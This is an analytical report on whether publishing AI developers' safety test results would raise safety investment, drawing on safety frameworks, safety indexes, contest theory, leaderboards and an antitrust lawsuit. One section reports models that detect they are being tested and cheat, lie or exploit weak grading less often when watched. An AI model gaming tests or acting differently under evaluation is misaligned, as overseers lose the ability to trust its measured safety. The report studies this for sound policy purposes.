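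AI tests also change much faster than hygiene rules. A restaurant owner knows roughly what an inspector will look for next year, while a developer may find that a new test has replaced the one it prepared for. This usefully discourages developers from preparing narrowly for any one test, but it also makes long safety projects harder to justify by the scores they will earn. When a test is new, a developer has no past results of its own to compare with, so it may rely more on its rivals' results to decide what is good enough.

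Leslie warned against applying the restaurant findings to every industry. In an account of the study from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he says a report card on health insurers would work less well because customers want different things from them. He adds that insurers might chase the best grade even if its criteria weren't ideal. AI models have at least as wide a range of customers. A school may want a model that refuses every question about hacking, while a company that tests networks for weaknesses may find the same model useless.

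In the other industries, researchers could also compare scores with separate records of harm, such as hospital admissions and fatal accidents. They used these records to uncover the problem with surgical report cards and found some evidence that OSHA's press releases worked. There is no comparably complete record of the harm AI models cause, so if safety scores improve, it will be much harder to tell whether the models have become safer.

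## What do AI developers learn about one another today, and how have they responded?

An AI developer can learn a good deal about a rival's latest model, but much less about how much effort the rival put into making it safe. When a leading company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the company has added. Rivals can read the card on the day of release, and can also use the model and run their own tests. They rarely find out how many people worked on its safety, how much computing power those people had or how long the company delayed the release for their work. OpenAI's account of its training pause in August 2026 was an exception.

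AI companies vary widely in how much detail they publish about their safety testing. Seven experts graded the safety practices of nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 3. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented how they had looked for dangerous capabilities, for instance by testing versions of their models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. xAI published no data on how well its model could do AI research, and several other companies gave the experts little to assess. None of the nine had run an experiment to measure how much its flagship model helped people cause harm.

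Some developers let outside organisations test their models before release, but the experts found almost no truly independent review. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish their findings.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions the exercise as something that could help companies judge one another's models. A company that runs the same test on its own model and a rival's can at least compare the two scores. But participation was voluntary, and a single exercise gives developers little reason to expect another,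 or to anticipate regret over its results.

### What only governments receive

New laws require developers to disclose more, but some of the most useful information goes only to the authorities. The table shows the main requirements for the largest developers.

| Rules | What rivals can read | What only the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Reports of critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models in use inside the company |
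| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and the report on each model, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework, the full report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |

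A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. Rivals can read it to learn what the company has promised to do. They can learn something about the results from a report on a model, but none of these laws prescribes a common set of tests, so two developers could both comply and publish results that nobody can compare. The incident reports are the best evidence of how models behave in real use, but a rival won't see them unless the developer or the press makes the incident public.

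The laws seem to have affected what companies publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated and expanded their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. So if developers disclosed more in 2026 than in 2025, competition over safety may explain little of the increase.

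### Models that rivals haven't seen

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public, but its own staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that outside testers did not finish until "after some period of broad internal use".

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish more than a system card. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. For internal models, the only risks that count are sabotage by the model and the automation of AI research. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a rival's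 information could be about seven months old by the time the next report appears.

That delay could determine whether rivals can hold back together. In the example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms with a seven-month delay could keep to a safe pace if the annual risk from going faster was 5.5%, but not if it was 5.2%.

Anthropic has to report sooner if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, however long its staff have already been using the model. If staff used a model for three months and Anthropic took another month to decide that it was significantly riskier, rivals might not hear about it until the fifth month.

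Anthropic may also remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version, but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees see the full report. If the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must read an almost complete version and publish an opinion. A rival would then learn what the reviewer thought of the risk without seeing all the evidence.

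### When a rival's weak safeguards become an excuse

Some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their own safeguards if a rival's are poor. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on one company's model may not protect anyone.

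Anthropic has since replaced its clause. The table shows what the other five companies had written by October 2025.

| Company | Text from | What the company may take into account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Whether a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Whether its model is meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
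| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would be impossible without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much the model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | How much help the model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Under Meta's wording, a capability result alone might be enough, because once a rival has released an equally capable model, the catastrophe no longer requires Meta's. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the wording, and Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

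OpenAI also set the clearest conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The section on marginal risk in the *Preparedness Framework* adds a promise to share information supporting the claim that its safeguards are more protective. When OpenAI published its additional framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. That summer, reviewers for the AI Safety Index still criticised OpenAI for leaving itself room to adjust to competitors' behaviour.

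Suppose Ash has a clause like OpenAI's and requires its safeguards to stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A public tracker then reports on Birch's new model. Ash could use the results as follows:

1. Birch's capability result shows that its model has crossed the same danger threshold as Ash's.
2. Birch's safety result shows that attackers get past its safeguards in 20% of attempts.
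3. Ash concludes that attackers will use Birch's model anyway, so weaker safeguards on its own model wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.
4. Ash announces that it will now accept a failure rate of 10% instead of 1%. Its safeguards would still be twice as good as Birch's by this measure.

Williams and colleagues think a company would currently struggle to do any of this reliably. It might overestimate a rival's capabilities by relying on promotional claims, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Publishing accurate results would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also make the clause easier to use, because a developer would no longer have to guess whether a rival had fallen behind on safety.

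Even with perfect information about Birch, Ash could be wrong about the total risk. Attackers may not know that Birch's model is more dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by using both models together. The number of accidents also depends on how many people use each model. Suppose Birch's model has 10 million users and causes one serious accident a year per million users, while Ash's has 90 million users and a tenth of that accident rate. Together they cause 19 accidents a year. If Ash relaxes its safeguards until its accident rate is 90% of Birch's, the total rises to 91, even though Ash is still more careful than Birch.

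Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If companies make ten separate decisions that each raise the total risk by 3%, the total rises by 34%, though each company can say its own contribution was small. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would hardly convince a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that its own safeguards can reduce risk only so much if a rival is reckless. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also fear being at a disadvantage if they are stricter than everyone else, although this reason appears in none of the frameworks. But a company that weakens its safeguards could lose customers' trust. It might also find it harder to defend itself in court, since it couldn't easily call a danger unforeseeable after building a safeguard against it. The brief describes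 no case in which a company had used such a clause.

These clauses apply when a rival has done worse, so they don't involve loser's regret. Ash would learn about Birch's 20% failure rate under full disclosure, but not under loser feedback, where only the best result is published.

### Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

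In place of the old commitment, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern models that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
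- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay. This applies to any model.

The promise about better safeguards comes closer to loser's regret than anything else in these policies, because it applies only if Anthropic could match the rival at a reasonable cost. To keep the promise, Anthropic needs to know what the safeguard is and what it would cost to copy, and it couldn't learn either from a test score alone.

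The promise to delay while in the lead could have the opposite result. Suppose Anthropic plans to delay a model for six months, but after two months OpenAI publishes results showing that it has an equally capable one. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its commitment to delay ends. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same problem, in which the leader becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is close. Secrecy doesn't solve it, because if rivals hide their best models, Anthropic may never have clear evidence that it is ahead. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in situations that these promises don't cover.

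Anthropic can still argue that a dangerous model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. If it relies heavily on that argument, it must publish a report comparing its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report.

GovAI's initial reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative". One reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Weakening commitments is the best-documented way developers have responded to one another. Anthropic, at least, responded to what it expected its rivals to do rather than to a published result. It acted in advance, as a bidder who anticipates regret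 does, but it weakened a commitment instead of raising a bid. There is no sign in these documents that developers also cut their safety budgets.

### Have poor ratings made developers safer?

The Future of Life Institute has graded some AI developers on safety since 2024, in an index meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". According to a forum post about the 2024 results, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic came first with a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing.

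The next table compares the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) with those from July 2026, the latest as of the start of December 2026. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
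| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | |

Four of the five lowest-rated companies scored lower the next time, and the five lost 0.24 points on average. If poor ratings led companies to improve, these five should have gained the most, as the worst-rated polluters did in Chatterji and Toffel's study. But seven months is a short time to build a safety team, and the experts may have expected more of companies as their models became more powerful.

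The small changes at the top mean very little. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and a company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas. If one of four reviewers grading an area gives a company a C instead of a B, the company's overall score falls by about 0.04, more than either Anthropic or OpenAI lost between the two editions. One reviewer was also new in 2026. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score slipped just below 2.3, and the institute printed the grade as a C+ in one part of the 2026 report and a C in another.

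The institute also added two indicators to the area that covers current harms, one on how companies handle serious incidents and the other on military use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that area rose, so the new indicators probably don't explain why their overall scores slipped. Both companies fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, yet OpenAI's score there was now the highest of all nine companies. This suggests that the reviewers had become stricter, rather than that OpenAI had simply started to test less.

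Weaker reporting probably explains part of xAI's fall. It didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade for sharing information dropped from C to D. But the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, a problem that better reporting wouldn't have fixed.

Meta is the most promising example of a company that improved after a poor rating. It published a more detailed framework, offered rewards to people who found flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and ran more tests, both internally and with outsiders. The tests and rewards count as safety investment because they cost money, but the framework costs little unless it changes what Meta builds or releases. Meta also faced the same legal deadlines as its competitors, and nothing in the index shows that it acted because of its grades.

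The ratings may have had more influence on disclosure. When the institute released the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026. Filling in a survey is much easier than delaying a model, so companies may do it even if they don't intend to change anything else.

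Another rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only how open companies are. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on 100 aspects of transparency, such as how they build their models and how people use them. The highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies. Their average score was 40, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

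The average also depends on which companies the researchers include. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14, and without them the average would have been about 45. Who wrote each report could matter too, because a company can add information that an outsider would miss. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

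Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. That counts against the idea that these ratings have put strong pressure on every company. But the conclusion is only an interpretation of the pattern of scores, because the researchers had no unrated companies for comparison.

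There seems to be no documented case of a developer increasing its safety investment because a rival had published a better safety result. The clearest recent increase was a response to problems caused by the developer's own models. When OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in August 2026, it said that the hack of Hugging Face and early test results for Astra had made the work more urgent. Rivals' results may still have an influence, since a company has little reason to announce that it is copying a competitor. Anthropic's Risk Reports might eventually provide better evidence, because they must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards.

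### Can a rival believe the scores?

A developer needs to know whether a rival's safety score is reliable before spending money to match it. Companies choose much of what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. One of its reviewers worried that companies were presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences were marginal for the largest risks.

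A company can mislead rivals without publishing a false number. Suppose the score of Birch's model varies between runs of a test with a standard deviation of two points. If Birch runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, its score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Ash might then spend money to close a gap that doesn't exist. Birch could also put most of its effort into the dangers that the public tests measure, much as surgeons turned away risky patients.

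A tracker that runs the same tests on every model avoids selective reporting of runs. But many models now detect when they are being tested, which can change their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

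On a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming test, and peralice's impression was that it lied and took advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, much of Fable 5.2's lead comes from recognising traps. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

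Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing it nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Models sometimes behave better in tests than in real use and sometimes worse, which makes the difference harder to correct for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use for six models at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models made the safe choice less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most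 often misunderstood what a test was about.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose substantially worsened them. This may explain why peralice's line had such a large effect, since the line revealed part of the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour. It doesn't explain why the line barely affected Fable 5.1.

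Differences like these could reverse a ranking. Suppose Ash's model makes the safe choice 96% of the time in real use but only 88% of the time in a public test, because it misunderstands the test. Birch's model makes the safe choice 93% of the time in real use and 91% in the test. Birch ranks higher, although Ash's model is safer. Ash may then spend money on a problem its customers rarely encounter, and Birch may decide its model is already safe enough.

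## Which disclosure rules could raise safety investment?

Gray Swan publishes scores after a model is released, when the developer can use them only for its next model. An evaluator could also publish interim results a few months before release, while Ash and Birch still have time to react. Whether this would make them work harder depends partly on how hard it is to do more work at that stage and on whether they know the problem can be solved.

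### Announcing the score at half-time

*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) models a two-stage contest between two competitors. Their scores in each stage depend on effort and luck, and the higher total wins. The organiser sees the score gap after the first stage but decides beforehand whether to announce it.

Both competitors usually work harder when they learn that the gap between them is small, and ease off when they learn that it is large. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be small or large, and one more unit of safety work is worth $3 million to each developer if the gap is small and $1 million if it is large. If nobody announces the gap, the extra unit is worth $2 million on average. Each developer adds work until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. In the table, a is the amount of work a developer has already done in the second stage.

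| Cost of the next unit ($ million) | Work if the gap is small | Work if the gap is large | Average with an announcement | Work without an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a² | 1.73 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| √a | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Announcing interim results doesn't change average effort if the cost of each extra unit of work rises at a constant rate. It lowers average effort if that cost rises at an increasing rate, and raises it if the cost rises at a decreasing rate. Just before a release, the cost of safety work may well rise at an increasing rate, because a developer can rent more computers in a week but can't hire experienced safety researchers that quickly. If so, announcing interim results would reduce total effort. But this is a guess, and Aoyagi thinks it is too early to draw practical lessons because economists don't agree on the shape of these cost curves.

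The evaluator also has to commit to the rule in advance. If it wanted more safety work and could choose what to announce, it would call every race close, and developers would soon stop believing it. Aoyagi suggests leaving the announcement to someone who doesn't benefit from the competitors' effort.

The date of an interim report matters less than whether there is one. According to *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, the date affects the size of a report's effect on total effort, but not whether the report raises or lowers it. The effect is largest when the report comes somewhat after the halfway point. A scheduled report can also make people work harder before it appears. Ederer (2010) finds that workers have this incentive when effort is worth more to those with more ability, because a good interim result makes a worker look more able. A developer might similarly do extra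 safety work before an interim test to convince its rivals that they can't catch up.

### When nobody knows whether the problem can be solved

In the contests discussed so far, competitors know that more work leads to a better score. But some safety problems may have no solution, and a rival's failure then gives everyone reason to doubt that one exists. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies contests of this kind.

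Suppose Ash and Birch are both looking for a training method that stops models from cheating. There is a 50% chance that such a method exists, and if it does, each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. Each developer can make two attempts, and the prize is $100 million. If both publish that their first attempt failed, the chance that the method exists falls to 20%, and a second attempt may not be worth its cost. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the most a developer would pay for a second attempt.

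| Who gets the prize | First results published | First results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer to succeed | $7.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Every developer that succeeds, in equal shares | $7.5 million | $10.4 million |

Hiding the results helps only if successful developers share the prize. After its own failure, Ash thinks there is a one in six chance that Birch has succeeded. If it has, the method certainly exists, and Ash can still win half the prize by finding it too. But if the first developer to succeed gets the whole prize, Ash gains nothing by finding the method after Birch, so secrecy only makes Ash worry that Birch has already won.

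A safety standard resembles a shared prize, because every developer that meets it can sell its AI model. A regulator that set a very demanding standard might therefore get more attempts to meet it by not publishing failures. This is an inference from the theoretical model, and it applies only when developers doubt that the standard can be met. When they know that a problem can be solved, publishing results and giving the whole prize to the first to succeed works best in the theoretical model.

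In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) find that an organiser can get the most effort by withholding all feedback at first and later announcing each success immediately. Early successes earn a better chance of the prize. In the early phase, contestants keep working partly because they don't know whether they have already succeeded. But a regulator could hardly keep a developer from learning its own test results.

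### A case where feedback makes no difference

In the two-stage all-pay auction in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, both players value the prize equally, and money bid in either stage counts the same. They compete until neither can expect a profit, so their total spending equals the value of the prize on average, whatever they learn between the stages.

The accompanying experiment tested four rules on 180 students in Abu Dhabi. After the first stage, students learned their rival's exact bid, only who was ahead, only whether the rival had reached a low cutoff, or only whether the rival had reached a high one. Under every rule, the two players together spent 7% to 9% more than the prize was worth, with no significant difference between the rules. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few per cent of the prize. Outside practice rounds, students always learned something about their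 rival's bid, so the experiment doesn't compare feedback with secrecy.

A wide gap still discouraged the student who was behind, which an organiser who looked only at total spending would miss. The estimates imply that when students saw exact bids, a student who had bid nothing dropped out about 48% of the time if they trailed by half the value of the prize, compared with 18% if they were level.

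### What public leaderboards do

The best field evidence comes from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. A public leaderboard shows every team's score during the contest. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests, which had an average prize of about $30,000 and almost 900 teams each.

All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall used a model of how teams decide to continue or quit to estimate what would have happened without one. They found that leaderboards increased the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from stronger teams. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

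They then ran an experiment that didn't rely on the model, putting 220 students into 44 small contests with a $50 gift card as the prize. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions on average, versus about 8 in the others, and their best scores were clearly higher. Roughly the same number of students took part in both groups, so the leaderboard seems to have worked mainly by getting participants to keep submitting.

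*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) shows why a leaderboard can also backfire. In its model, each competitor can pay for another attempt in each round, and the best single result wins. With two competitors, ten rounds and attempts that average 8 points, a competitor who sees only her own results should stop once one of her attempts scores at least 12.16 points.

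A leaderboard can make a contestant more or less likely to try again. In the last round, someone with 13 points who would otherwise stop should try again if she sees that her rival has 14. Someone with 5 points who would otherwise try again should give up if she sees that her rival has 20. In short contests, the discouragement can outweigh the encouragement because whoever is behind has little time to catch up. Their laboratory experiment used contests where the theory predicted this, and the results largely confirmed the prediction.

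AI developers release models repeatedly, so a developer that falls behind with one model can try again with the next, which favours a leaderboard. But unlike a Kaggle team, a developer can respond to a poor safety score by concentrating on capability instead. Many public leaderboards for capability already exist. If these raise effort as Kaggle's does, the lack of equally prominent safety leaderboards may be drawing effort away from safety.

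Kaggle also guards against gaming by calculating the public scores from one part of the test data and deciding the winner from another part, which it keeps secret. The team at the top of the public leaderboard won only about half of the contests. A safety tracker could likewise publish scores from familiar tests and base any award or certificate on tests that developers have never seen.

### When publication helps competitors do less

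In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped customers would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Neither stronger demand nor a shortage of capacity seemed to explain the rise. Firms had been winning customers with confidential discounts, and firms have less reason to offer a discount if rivals will see and match it.

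Safety could suffer in the same way, even if developers never spoke to one another. Suppose a better safeguard would cost Ash $30 million and win it $10 million of business each quarter until Birch matched it. If Birch took a year to notice and catch up, Ash would earn $40 million, more than the safeguard cost. If published scores let Birch catch up in six months, Ash would earn only $20 million and wouldn't build it. Birch would make the same calculation, so both models would stay less safe.

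This can happen only if safety attracts customers and if rivals can match it quickly. Concrete firms can change a price in a day, but copying a safeguard may take months, so the effect is probably weaker for AI. By the same reasoning, disclosure can also discourage capability races, as in Gan's model of labs that publish all their findings. No study seems to have tested for either effect among AI developers.

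### Can developers legally slow down together?

A lawsuit in the United States concerns a different kind of coordination. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

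That distinction favours disclosure by an outside tracker. If Birch reads a published score and decides on its own to delay a model, it has not made an agreement with anyone. A private exchange of test results and release plans would be riskier. This is an inference from the plaintiffs' argument, and no court has ruled on it.

Public statements may also carry antitrust risk. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on such statements and cites no internal documents. It alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On that reasoning, a lawyer might even call a safety policy an offer if it promises restraint on condition that rivals show the same restraint.

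Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. The complaint cites Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk and Altman's reply as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies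 already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. A company can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert thought an organisation that sets technical standards could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Shared tests could raise this problem if the largest developers designed them and smaller ones couldn't afford to take them.

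### Comparing eight rules

The table compares eight disclosure rules by their likely effect on safety investment. Every prediction is an inference, because nobody has tested how any of these rules affects AI developers' safety budgets. The last column describes the evidence behind each inference.

| Rule | How it could work | Expected effect on safety investment | Main condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
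| Outcome only, such as an award for the safest model | Developers compete for the award without seeing scores | Small increase | The award is valuable | Theory and laboratory contests |
| Best safety score only | Loser's regret, and a higher idea of what is good enough | Increase, probably after the first results appear | Better safety wins business at an affordable cost | Conflicting in single auctions, stronger in repeated ones |
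| All safety scores, with names | Comparison with rivals, and pressure from customers and investors | Increase for many trailing developers, possible decrease for leaders | Someone can penalise a poor score | Strongest of the eight: leaderboards and other industries, with some failures |
| Anonymous distribution of scores | Comparison without publicity | Small increase for developers below average | Developers care about a ranking that nobody else sees | Weak and indirect |
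| Pass or fail against a threshold | Fear of failing | Increase up to the threshold, none above it | Failing is costly and the threshold is demanding | Good theory, little direct evidence |
| Disclosure to a regulator only | Fear of enforcement | Increase if the regulator acts, otherwise little | The regulator has enough power and skill | Weak |
| Safety results published, capability results withheld | Pressure on safety without showing how close the race is | Increase if the race is close and decisive, uncertain otherwise | The two kinds of result can be separated | Models that disagree |
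| Delayed publication | Developers expect publicity, but rivals learn less | Smaller increase than with immediate publication | The results still matter when they appear | Theory only, with mixed predictions |

If only the best score were published, the leading developer couldn't see how far ahead it was, and other developers couldn't use a weak rival as an excuse to invest little in safety. But the least careful developer would also escape publicity, and customers wouldn't know to avoid its model.

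An anonymous distribution would be less useful for collusion, because developers would find it harder to see who had deviated. If it covered released models, it wouldn't stay anonymous for long, because anyone can retest those models and match the scores to developers. It would suit incident reports better. Regulators could publish each unnamed developer's number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, and a developer could then learn that its rate was unusually high, which it can't find out today.

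Disclosing results only to a regulator would lose the effect of publicity, which made nearby employers safer in Johnson's study of workplace inspections. A regulator can still use confidential results to stop a dangerous release, which may matter more than any change in budgets.

A delay in publishing scores weakens the effect of publicity most when developers release models often. If a developer replaces its main model every three months and scores appear after six, each score describes a model that most customers no longer use. A short delay can still be worthwhile if it gives the developer time to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit.

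On this evidence, the best way to raise safety investment is to publish every developer's safety scores by name, using the same tests for all. Two changes might prevent the worst side effects. Keeping some tests secret would make the scores harder to game, and a minimum standard would give the leading developer less reason to relax when its rivals score worse. The standard would have to rise as models became more capable, or a developer far above it could still cut back.

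### When a safety result is also a capability result

Tests of dangerous capabilities make it difficult to keep the benefits of disclosure while withholding capability results to avoid speeding up the race, because a customer or regulator needs both capability and safety results to judge the risk. Suppose Ash's new model can break into 30 of 40 test networks (a capability result), and its safeguards stop 99% of users' attempts to misuse it (a safety result). The 1% failure rate matters far more for this model than for one that can break into only two networks.

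Sometimes a single evaluation result is evidence about both safety and capability. A developer may argue that its model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, with a poor capability result as the only evidence. Publishing that result would reassure the public and also show rivals how far behind the developer is.

An outside evaluator could avoid some of this by publishing only a single verdict on each model's overall risk. Ash's model might pass because its safeguards are strong, and Birch's because it can break into only two networks. If the evaluator announced only that both had passed, neither developer would learn how capable the other's model was. But Birch also wouldn't learn that Ash had a safeguard worth copying, and the public would have to trust the evaluator.

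If developers publish their capability results only when these are reassuring, everyone can guess what a missing result means. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to issue the same kind of statement for every model, on a schedule that didn't depend on the results. Even then, a developer might reveal a model's capabilities by explaining its precautions, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Withholding a model's capability results protects little once rivals can test the model themselves, so secrecy matters mainly for models that a company uses only internally. Those models are also the most important ones to check when verifying a promise to slow down. An evaluator could confirm that each developer had stayed below a certain level of capability without revealing how close it had come. It would be safer for a government to set that level, because companies that chose it together would be making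 the kind of agreement that the subscribers call illegal in their lawsuit.
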